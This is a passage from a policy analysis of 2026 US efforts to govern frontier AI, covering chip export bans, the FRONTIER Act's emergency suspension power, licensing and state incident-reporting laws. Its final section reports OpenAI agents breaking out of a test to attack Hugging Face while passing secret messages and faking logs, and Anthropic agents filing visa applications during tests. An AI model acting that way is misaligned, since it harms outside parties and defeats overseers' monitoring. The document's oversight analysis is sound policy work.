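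Khawam sees good reasons to prefer review to a ban. Congress would write a ban for the threats of the moment, and the ban might survive through inertia after the reasons for it had gone. Review also lets the executive quietly withdraw a sale that Congress dislikes. But he concedes that review works only if the executive accepts Congress's role, and that a ban is much stronger when the president does not.

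A ban would also have constitutional precedent. Congress already prohibits arms exports to states that sponsor terrorism, subject to a presidential waiver. In its defence act for fiscal 1999, it tightened export controls on commercial satellites by moving responsibility for them from the Commerce Department to the State Department.

The disapproval vote has become less prominent. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), which Republican Jim Banks introduced in April with Elizabeth Warren and others, keeps the certifications and the 30-day wait, and doubles the notice period in summer. But its clause on when BIS may issue a licence no longer mentions a joint resolution. Banks's summary of the version for the defence bill, published in WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), describes an 18-month ban on the most advanced chips and certification to Congress for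 lesser ones. It does not mention a vote either. Congress can always block a sale by passing an ordinary law, but it would not have the fast procedure.

### How the defence bill got its chip provisions

A similar effort failed last year. The Senate passed Banks's GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers priority in buying advanced chips. Nvidia then led a lobbying campaign against it, with White House support, and negotiators dropped the measure from the final defence bill.

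This year's attempt also looked uncertain for months. The House passed a defence bill without comparable provisions, and on 23 November the Senate's ban was still only a proposed amendment, according to Kasanmascheff, in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. The last lawmaker whose approval the negotiators needed was Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee. He gave it on 3 December, as reported by Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. People familiar with the talks told her that three bills would go in with minimal changes:

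- The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months, and would restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in overseas data centres.
- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require a way to track exported chips or monitor stocks of them.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales of chip-making machines, including those of the Dutch company ASML. Negotiators softened it, so suppliers could still service restricted machines with US permission.

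Leaders had not released the final text as of 4 December, and accounts of it differ. Lau and colleagues describe the ban in a revised November draft as permanent. If the ban lasts 18 months and Trump signs the bill in late December, it could end in June 2028, seven months before he leaves office. BIS would then regain its discretion unless Congress extended the ban.

Trump has reason to accept such a law. He has said repeatedly that China should not get Blackwell chips, so he would be giving up a power he says he doesn't want to use. A law would still be more reliable than his word, since his administration reversed itself on the H20 within months.

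To block a chip ban in the defence bill, President Trump would have to veto the whole bill. He vetoed a defence bill in December 2020 over other matters, and Congress overrode him by 322 to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate, the only override of his first term. A chip ban in a defence bill is therefore far safer from a veto than a resolution against a single sale. The main danger is delay, because a veto late in December would leave little time to override before the present Congress ends on 3 January.

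The Nvidia scandal helped the provisions get this far. In late October the New York Times reported that US intelligence officials believed a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys Nvidia chips, was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Megaspeed already faced allegations of helping restricted chips reach China. Huang acknowledged an affair and resigned on 12 November, and the board reinstated him 11 days later after Trump lobbied its directors. House Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries supported adding chip limits to the defence bill. Scott signalled his support "for the first time" on the day he chaired a hearing with Huang, according to a Politico report in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

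The scandal does not explain all of this. The House committee had voted 42 to 2 nine months before the scandal broke, and Banks's bill had sponsors from both parties in April. Neither chamber has yet voted on the final package, so nobody can count how many members changed their minds. The change is clearer among the leaders, who this time kept the provisions when they could have let them be dropped in private talks, as happened in 2025.

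The executive moved faster than Congress. The House passed a bill on remote access in January, but it had not become law when the Commerce Department issued a rule on 16 November. The rule, which took effect three days later, requires licences for advanced chips going to any data centre that supplies large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. It also formally rescinded Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The Chinese developer Moonshot AI soon cancelled a $150 million lease of Blackwell chips. A later Commerce Secretary could withdraw the November rule just as quickly.

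### Computing power at home

Export law does not apply when an American developer installs chips in Texas, and no federal law requires a licence to train a model on them. Legislatures affect domestic computing power mostly through rules on land, electricity and construction.

The most important recent example is a law to speed up federal permits for energy and infrastructure, which the Senate passed by 63 to 32 and Trump signed on 3 December. Federal regulators will require new data centres to have plans either to pay for the extra electricity demand they cause or to build their own supply, according to AP's *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects*. The White House expects the law to lead to more data centres because it shortens environmental reviews and makes projects harder to challenge in court.

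The law also limits the government's ability to revoke permits that earlier administrations granted, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Congress Passes Landmark Permitting Reform Bill* (2026). Congress has thereby limited the executive's discretion in a way that favours building, because a future president will find it harder to slow AI development by withdrawing federal permits from data centres.

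In November voters approved more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects for AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Bills pending in Congress would make operators disclose their energy and water use, or pay the full cost of the power and infrastructure they need. These bills address a data centre's effect on its surroundings, regardless of which model a developer trains there. A developer with a dangerous model could comply with all of them, and could avoid a local ban by building in the next county.

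## Would a licensing law strengthen the legislature or the executive?

A licensing law would give both branches more power over developers, but the executive would get most of it. Congress would vote once, on the rules, and an agency would then decide each case. Congress would need a new law to reverse a decision the president supported, and he could veto that law. However, the executive already stops some releases under laws that Congress wrote for other purposes, so a carefully drafted statute could leave Congress stronger than it was in June 2026. Congress has not passed a licensing law as of 4 December. The leading bill would license auditors rather than models, and let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model in an emergency.

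### The idea of a licence

A licensing rule forbids an activity until a public authority permits it. On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke the licence. Two months later, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023), written partly by employees of frontier developers, made a fuller case for regulation. It argued that dangerous abilities can emerge unexpectedly, that a developer can't reliably prevent misuse of a model after deployment, and that models spread quickly. It proposed that regulators set safety standards, require developers to register and report, and enforce the standards, possibly by requiring a licence to deploy a model or even to train one.

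The argument for acting before release is strongest for published weights, since nobody can recall them. The timing of government action also affects who holds power. Under a licensing rule, an agency that does nothing blocks the release. If the agency instead has to order a developer to stop, doing nothing lets the release go ahead. A slow, underfunded or politically timid agency would therefore be stricter under a licensing rule.

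Enthusiasm for licences faded. Altman told another Senate committee in May 2025 that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* contrasts OpenAI's open advocacy of licensing in 2023 with the federal government's later opposition to state rules on frontier AI. *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House published a legislative framework in March 2026 that opposed creating any new federal body to write rules for AI broadly.

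### What the FRONTIER Act would license

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The leaders of a separate House commission on AI, including Ted Lieu, said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026). On 23 July Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues, three Republicans and three Democrats in all, introduced a shorter bill covering only frontier models (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The bill, H.R. 9925, is still pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026).

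The text, U.S. Congress' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), covers any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and puts heavier duties on bigger developers:

- Every frontier developer must publish a report on a new model no later than its launch.
- A "large" developer has had revenue above $50 million and AI development spending of at least $1 billion over the past three years. It must publish a safety framework, comply with it and pay for a yearly audit.
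- A "very large" developer has had revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion over the same period. It must also hire an independent verification organisation, a private body that continuously judges whether its precautions are adequate.

The Commerce Department would license these verifiers. Large developers would only have to register, which means filing a statement about their ownership and contacts and paying a fee. The bill gives officials no grounds to refuse a complete filing, so they would learn who is building frontier models but could not use registration to decide who may build them.

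A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the detailed rules. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office calls this rulemaking authority "narrow", but the authority covers the minimum content of every safety framework and the test for when a modified model needs a new report. The verifiers would judge each developer on whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That standard is very open, so Congress would leave others to decide how many lives or dollars a useful model may put at risk.

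A verifier can recommend changes, and the developer has 14 days to explain what it will do about them. The bill doesn't directly oblige the developer to make the changes, though the Under Secretary's rules could require corrective action in some circumstances.

### The emergency order

Section 8 lets the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use if the Secretary finds an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute, in one of several listed ways, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The listed ways include help with a cyber weapon that isn't publicly available.

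An order would go through these stages:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order on a preliminary view of the risk. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too close to allow it.
2. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing. The department holds it and decides within 30 days of the request, and the Secretary has to show adequate evidence for the order.
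3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To continue the suspension, the Secretary must issue a final order with a full written finding.
4. The final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, but only with a new finding each time.

The bill's procedure is much better for Congress and the developer than the one used in June, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used a private letter to make Anthropic take Fable 5 offline. Under the bill, the commerce and judiciary committees in both chambers would get a copy of each order and its basis within three days. In June, the deadline would have been the 15th. Instead, four House members wrote to Lutnick on the 18th to ask for the facts. Each order would also have to state the conditions for lifting it.

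The bill does less to involve the courts. Until the Secretary issued a final order, a court could hear a challenge to a provisional one only on the claim that the law, or the Secretary's authority under it, is unconstitutional. If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse, the courts might never review it. The June shutdown lasted 18 days, so it would have fitted within the 45-day period. A company that thought officials were punishing it for its opinions, as Anthropic argued about the Pentagon, might also have to wait, because its complaint would be about one order rather than the law.

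Once an order is final, the federal district court in Washington can set it aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful, but by then a competitor may have taken the developer's customers.

The most valuable clause for Congress makes section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the president, to limit a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Any action outside the section would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue. The clause would stop officials from improvising with older laws, but only when they act wholly or substantially because of that risk. Lutnick's letter instead cited the risk that foreign military intelligence would get the model, so the administration could argue that such a letter remains lawful. Anthropic could have answered that officials also publicly called the jailbreak a route to a cyber weapon, but a judge would have had to decide which reason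 mattered. If Congress wants the clause to cover a repeat of June's events, it should name export controls in it.

The emergency power would also take effect as soon as the bill became law, while the duties to publish a framework and undergo audits would begin at least a year later. Until then, the executive would have the power without the audits that are supposed to inform its use.

### One model under four bills

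Suppose a company has earned $20 billion and spent $15 billion on AI in three years. It has trained a model using 3 × 10^26 operations, and its testers find that the model can take over the control systems of water utilities without help. Nobody has misused the model yet. The company plans to launch it in two weeks.

Several proposals besides the FRONTIER Act could apply. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment, Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar followed in September with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.

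| Proposal | Who decides | Trigger | Standard | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Commerce Secretary | More than 10^26 operations, plus a finding of danger | Imminent catastrophic risk | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Energy Department runs the tests | More than 10^26 operations | Participation in the testing programme | Only against a developer that doesn't take part |
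| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security Secretary, after consultation | A catastrophic incident or the threat of one | Catastrophic harm | Emergency orders, including shutdown |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Congress, in the statute | A model that meets the definition | Listed capabilities | Ban on release |

Under the FRONTIER Act, the company's verifier would have access to the test results. If the verifier concluded that the launch posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the launch or do nothing, and the bill sets no deadline for that decision. He would have to consult the Under Secretary but wouldn't need the Under Secretary's agreement.

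If he did nothing, the company could launch unless doing so violated its own safety framework. In that case, the U.S. Attorney General could ask a court for an injunction, as could the attorney general of any state that had signed up to receive the company's reports. A state's request would be the only way to stop the launch without relying on the president's appointees.

Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, an AI company would have to hand over what the Energy Department asked for and let it test the model. Launching without taking part would cost at least $1 million a day. But if the company cooperated, a bad test result would not by itself make the launch illegal. The senators had gone further in September 2023, when they proposed licensing by an independent body. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found a similar gap in another proposal,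 under which CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, must evaluate a model before release but can't block the release. Developers may release the model if CAISI misses its deadline.

A deadline of that kind changes how Congress can use its control of spending. Cutting the testers' budget would let more models reach the public unexamined, whereas under a licence with no deadline, the same cut would delay releases. The institute concludes that the requirement will be effective only if CAISI has enough staff and equipment to keep up with every frontier release.

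The Kill Switch Act's effect would depend on what triggers its shutdown power, which sources describe differently. Crowell & Moring describe a power to order a shutdown when AI systems cause certain catastrophic incidents. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a wider power that also covers systems that could cause such damage. On the narrower description, the Homeland Security Secretary would have to wait until an incident had occurred. The Department of Homeland Security would consult the Commerce Secretary and the country's intelligence chief. The bill would also require developers to maintain the technical ability to shut their systems down, which is useful on either description.

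Sanders and Casar's bill would leave officials the least discretion. It would ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. Its criteria for superintelligence include the capacity to access secured systems without authorisation, which the model in this example clearly has. If meeting one criterion is enough, Congress would have decided the case in advance. But many ordinary security tools can get into secured systems, and an official with discretion could distinguish a research tool from a weapon more easily than Congress could in a statutory definition.

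### Revisions in November

On 19 November Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. The reported changes do not address who can stop a model. Politico, as cited by Lau and colleagues, reported that the new version would override only weaker state laws, expand incident reporting, and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

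In the water-utility example, the revision would therefore matter mainly if the company had used its model to build the next one, because auditors would then examine that work too. The Secretary could still only suspend the launch or do nothing, as in July, unless Trahan also changed section 8.

Obernolte had not signed on to the revision as of 1 December, and Trahan may proceed without him. That would make a law harder to pass, because even the new Democratic majorities will need some Republican votes.

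On the same day as Trahan's summary, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline of a SAFE AI Act. Senator Mark Warner has a separate proposal with the same name, which would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology lead a process to test and verify models. All the bills introduced in this Congress expire on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them whatever happens in December.

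### Writing the threshold into the law

A legislature can decide which models a law covers by writing a threshold into the statute for the number of operations used in training. This leaves officials little to interpret, and they can't exempt a favoured company by redefining what the law covers. But the threshold becomes outdated as training methods improve, because developers can get the same dangerous ability with less computing power. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations would fall outside the FRONTIER Act even if it were highly capable of attacking water utilities.

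The bill allows the Under Secretary to raise its thresholds by regulation but not to lower them. Officials could therefore exempt developers from the law on their own, but only Congress could extend it to a smaller, more dangerous model. This protects companies from an agency that wants to expand its reach, but it protects the public less well because the thresholds need to fall as efficiency improves.

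The U.S. *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, a bill that never became law, took a more even approach. At least every two years, the Commerce Secretary would have sent Congress any recommended changes to the definition of a covered model, based on what models could do. Congress would have kept the power to widen or narrow the definition, but it might never have acted.

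Courts won't force Congress to be this precise. The nondelegation doctrine requires Congress to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, but the Supreme Court last struck down a statute on this ground in 1935. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it again applied this lenient test and accepted that private bodies may help an agency that makes the final decisions. Courts would very probably uphold the FRONTIER Act's comparison of benefits and risks and its use of private verifiers.

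Judges are stricter when an agency claims a huge new power under an old or vague law. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authorisation from Congress for agency decisions of great economic and political importance. This "major questions doctrine" gives the executive a reason to ask Congress for a frontier AI law. The law would have to explicitly grant the power to stop a model, and that grant would make the executive's position in court stronger than it was in June.

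Under *Loper Bright*, a court reviewing a final order would interpret "impending" and "materially contribute" for itself, but would probably leave most technical judgments about the model to the Secretary. When Congress delegates power in vague terms, some of that power therefore goes to judges.

### Laws that expire

The June draft's audit and transparency duties would have ended after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The July bill has no expiry date. The Hawley-Blumenthal programme would end after seven years unless renewed.

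An expiry date lets either chamber end a delegation by declining to renew it, and the president can't veto a refusal to pass a bill. An expiry date also avoids the constitutional problem in *Chadha*, the ruling against legislative vetoes, because both chambers and the president approve the date when they enact the law.

But developers who dislike the law get the same advantage, since they only need to persuade one chamber to do nothing. The clause that makes the emergency power exclusive should outlast the rest of the law. If the two lapsed together, the executive could go back to using export letters, and Congress would have lost its notices and written reasons.

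### Who runs the agency

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary alone would appoint the Under Secretary who writes the Act's rules, with no Senate vote. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that the president appoints and the Senate confirms every other Under Secretary of Commerce. The June draft gave many of these duties to CAISI's director, whom the Secretary would also have appointed (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*), and according to the essay, the sponsors apparently kept this method of appointment when they changed the official's title.

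Requiring Senate confirmation of the country's most important AI regulator would be an easy amendment, and from January it would give a Democratic Senate a vote on the appointment. The effect would be limited, because the Senate already confirms the Commerce Secretary, who makes the emergency decisions, and presidents can fill vacancies with acting officials for months.

The president's power to dismiss officials is a bigger limit. He can fire the secretaries of Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security at any time, so confirmation gives senators a say in who takes the job but not in what the official does under pressure from the White House. Congress has sometimes tried to prevent such pressure by creating commissions whose members the president could dismiss only for cause. The Supreme Court allowed this protection in 1935 but rejected it for an agency with a single director in *Seila Law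 v. CFPB* (2020). In May 2025, the Court let Trump keep members of two multi-member boards out of office while they challenged their dismissals.

Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic senator-elect, nonetheless wants an independent AI safety agency. Fixed terms and members from both parties might still make interference more visible. But Congress would be unwise to rely on independence as its main protection. Published reasons, time limits and access to a court become more important when an agency isn't independent.

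### Requiring Congress to approve

Congress could also provide that a major rule takes effect only after both chambers pass a joint resolution approving it and the president signs. Either chamber could then block the rule by doing nothing, whereas a resolution of disapproval must pass both chambers and can be vetoed by a president who wants the rule. This satisfies *Chadha* because the rule gets its force from a measure enacted like any other law. Judges would also have less reason to doubt that Congress wanted the rule, although they could still interpret its wording.

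A congressional vote would suit slow, general decisions, such as a change in the compute threshold or the minimum content of a safety framework. It would be a bad way to decide whether to suspend a model that is about to help someone attack a water system, because Congress might be in recess and members would have to judge classified test results within days.

A combination could work better. The Secretary could suspend a model at once, but Congress would have to approve by vote any suspension longer than, say, 135 days (the combined length of a provisional order and one final order under the FRONTIER Act). The executive could still act quickly, and Congress would decide on long-term bans. However, a suspension might lapse because the Senate was too busy to vote, even if the model was still unsafe. Voting on one company's product would also invite lobbying and claims that Congress was punishing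 the company by name, which the Constitution forbids. Voting on a class of capabilities instead would avoid most of this second problem.

The bill as introduced has no such vote. Congress would still receive the notices, a report from the department every six months, and a yearly study from its auditor, the Government Accountability Office, on whether the private verifiers are independent of the industry.

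### Does licensing protect the incumbents?

Critics have suspected since 2023 that large AI companies like licences because they can afford them. A company with a thousand lawyers and safety researchers can prepare an application while it works on its next model, but a start-up might run out of money waiting for an answer. Regulators also tend to learn about an industry from the companies they see most often, and may come to share those companies' view of what makes a developer responsible. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that regulation could entrench leading companies and that those companies could capture the regulator.

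The usual reply is to exempt small developers. The FRONTIER Act does this fairly generously. It requires an annual audit only after $1 billion of AI spending and continuous verification only after $10 billion, and a company that can spend that much can afford a verifier. The institute counts only about five frontier developers at present, so the law would mostly burden the incumbents.

Exemptions don't fully answer the objection. A start-up becomes a serious competitor at about the point where it crosses the threshold. The July bill also covers some challengers that the June draft would have missed. The draft covered companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, while the bill covers those with $50 million over three years if they have spent enough. A new company with rich investors and few customers could therefore face an audit earlier. This is sensible for safety, since how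 dangerous a model is doesn't depend on whether it has made money yet.

Altman's change of mind is some evidence against the cruder version of the objection, that incumbents want licences simply to keep out rivals. By 2025, when OpenAI had more to protect, he opposed mandatory approval. He may have concluded that delays would hurt OpenAI more than its competitors, especially those in China.

The objection also assumes that the alternative to licensing is a free market, which no longer exists. The largest developers have already helped shape the confidential framework for pre-release review, and a start-up has no way to appeal. Under a statute, a start-up could at least comment on a public draft and challenge a final emergency order in court.

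The risk of capture is greater with the verifiers. Very large developers would choose and pay them, and if there are only about five possible clients, losing one would cost a verifier much of its income. The bill requires conflict-of-interest rules and lets the Under Secretary revoke a licence, but it also makes verifiers immune from almost all lawsuits if a model they assessed causes a catastrophe. The institute suggests that with so few developers, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent. A government-run assessment would remove the commercial conflict but give even more of the work to officials the president can dismiss.

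## What must developers report, and does it reach legislators?

Developers of frontier models must report a narrow class of serious incidents to California and, from January 2027, to New York and Illinois. Legislators in the three states are entitled only to an annual anonymised summary. Congress gets nothing comparable, although the White House said in October 2026 that it was considering a mandatory federal rule.

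A reporting duty blocks nothing. A developer that files every form on time can still release whatever it likes. The duty does affect who learns of a danger while there is time to act, and that depends on the kind of report:

- From a report on a training run, officials learn that a company is building a very large model, months before anyone can test it. They can ask how the company protects the weights, but nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do.
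- Test results show what the finished model can do. If they arrive on launch day, nobody outside the company can act on them beforehand.
- Reports on internal use cover the period when only the developer has the model.
- An incident report comes after something has gone wrong. It can help officials contain the damage and prevent a repeat.

### A federal rule that lasted 15 months

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It required companies to report to the federal government if they were training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations (FLOP). They had to describe the training, how they protected the model's weights, and the results of red-team tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23 operations.

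Biden did this without a vote in Congress by relying on the Defense Production Act, which officials later threatened to use against Anthropic. The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start collecting reports. In September 2024 the department's export-control bureau proposed a regulation to require the reports quarterly, but had not finished it when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

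Trump could end the reporting duty without a vote in Congress because it rested only on an executive order. A president can create such a duty in months, whereas California's legislature took most of 2025 to pass a narrower one, but a later president can revoke the order just as easily. The order's reporting threshold survived because California's legislators wrote the same figure into a statute.

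### What the three states require

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers anyone who has trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 operations. It puts extra duties on "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

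Developers must publish a report on a new model by the time they deploy it, but they don't have to tell the state when they start a training run. Large developers must include a summary of their catastrophic-risk tests and the results. "Deploy" means making the model available to a third party, so developers don't have to publish this report for a model that stays inside the company.

Large developers must send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, confidential summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for six weeks before announcing it, so a quarterly summary could have reached the state after the announcement.

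Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Only the Attorney General can sue a large developer that fails to report. The fine is at most $1 million per violation, which is less than half an hour's revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year.

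New York's RAISE Act has a shorter deadline for reporting incidents than California's law because legislators insisted on one. Governor Kathy Hochul had proposed California's 15 days, and only for incidents that had definitely happened. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that legislative leaders got her to accept 72 hours and a duty to report once a company reasonably believes an incident has occurred. Legislators made concessions on other provisions. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final Act has no third-party audit and lower fines than the original proposal.

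Illinois's SB 315 also sets a 72-hour deadline and requires developers to report to both the state's emergency agency and its Attorney General, according to the sponsor's account on the Illinois Senate Democrats website. Fines run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, Hoodline (2026) reported from the bill.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
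|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with safety frameworks and audits a year later |
| Usual deadline for incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General |
| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly, for large developers |
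| First summary for legislators | January 2027 | January 2028 | January 2029 |

Illinois is the first state to require audits, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Before that, a draft of California's SB 53 required annual audits from 2030. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee chose that date to give a young auditing industry time to grow, but legislators dropped the clause. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that without it, enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

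An audit is only as useful as the standard it applies. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, said at a December event that lawmakers must first define what an AI audit would measure (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He represents companies that would pay for the audits, but his concern is reasonable. An auditor who checks whether a developer followed its own safety framework may learn little about whether the framework is any good.

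### What reaches the legislature

California legislators have no right to see incident reports. Under the statute, the Attorney General or the Office of Emergency Services "may" share reports with legislators and the governor, although CalMatters (2025) wrote that reports "will be shared" with them. Before sharing a report, officials must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. New York's Department of Financial Services has similar discretion to send reports to other government bodies, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

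Legislators are entitled to the annual summary. California's first summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. New York's goes only to the governor and legislative leaders. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the Illinois version as a public report that will also recommend updates to the law.

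The summaries will be hard to make both anonymous and useful. With only about five frontier developers, an account detailed enough to help legislators write a better law would often identify the company. The summaries will also arrive late, since legislators may not learn of an incident in early January until the following January.

California's Legislature will get two other annual reports. The Attorney General will summarise what whistleblowers have disclosed, again without names. The Department of Technology will recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a large developer. The Department's report may be more useful, because legislators, who decide whether to change the definitions, can put a recommended one straight into a bill.

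### Four weeks from attack to hearing

In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The main dates come from OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, KQED and the San Francisco news site Mission Local:

- In May, OpenAI detected irregular activity, as it later acknowledged.
- On 11–13 July, the agents attacked Hugging Face.
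- On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed the breach.
- On 20 July, OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. It announced this within days.
- On 10 August, a California Assembly committee questioned state officials about the attack.

The hearing took place four weeks after the attack ended and three weeks after OpenAI identified its agents. Legislators could hold it because OpenAI had disclosed the incident publicly. Jonathan Snow, of the Office of Emergency Services, testified that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

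The reporting threshold is high. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident involve death, injury or the actual harm from a catastrophe, on the same scale as in the FRONTIER Act (more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage). The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. It excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".

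Snow's conclusion is open to dispute on the fourth kind. According to Mission Local, the agents left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. They did this during a hacking test, which isn't obviously designed to elicit deception of the developer. The state could still argue that the episode didn't materially increase the risk of a catastrophe. The statute sets no method for measuring that, and OpenAI would have had to make the first judgment itself.

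A shorter deadline alone would not have helped much. Counting from 20 July, California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 4 August, well after OpenAI's announcement, and New York's 72-hour deadline on 23 July. New York's "reasonable belief" test could matter more. If the signs in May had been enough for OpenAI to suspect a reportable incident, a report would have been due weeks before the attack. But outsiders can't tell what OpenAI knew in May. The independent investigators who published a report in late August could examine only 26 June to 13 July, and had agreed not to assess how well the company investigated or fixed the problem.

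Pressure to widen the definition followed. OpenAI publicly asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Fortune, 2026). On 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom told state agencies to propose changes, including a duty to report "a range of loss-of-control incidents" (Jefferson Public Radio, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The state published its recommendations for legislation two months later (Varona, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*, 2026).

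The Office of Emergency Services has a fair concern about making the reporting requirement too broad. A spokesperson told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". If developers had to report every odd result in testing, officials might miss the serious ones. A duty to report whenever a model gets into an outside system without permission would be much narrower, and it would have covered the Hugging Face attack without requiring anyone to estimate the odds of a catastrophe.

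### The federal plan

Jay Clayton, who leads Trump's Super Intelligence Force, said on 17 October that incident reporting was a central priority. He wants a timely, comprehensive process for companies and federal agencies to identify harms and coordinate their response, according to MeriTalk. He said the public wants the government to be "the cop on the beat" and that developers are responsible even when their models act autonomously.

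Clayton cited one case as a reason to consider making reports mandatory. Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August. Clayton said officials had immediately told Anthropic to help the affected bodies and prevent a recurrence.

Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) reported that the Force will also review how agencies learn of AI-related breaches and jailbreaks, and recommend better ways to respond, including under existing government powers. The Force's recommendations are due to the president in February 2027. The deadlines reported on 3 December for the White House accord concern internal controls and audits, not incident reports.

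Clayton has not said what law would make reporting compulsory. Trump could ask Congress for a statute such as the FRONTIER Act, which contains reporting duties. He could also try to use the Defense Production Act, as Biden did, but the next president could cancel that requirement as easily as Trump cancelled Biden's.

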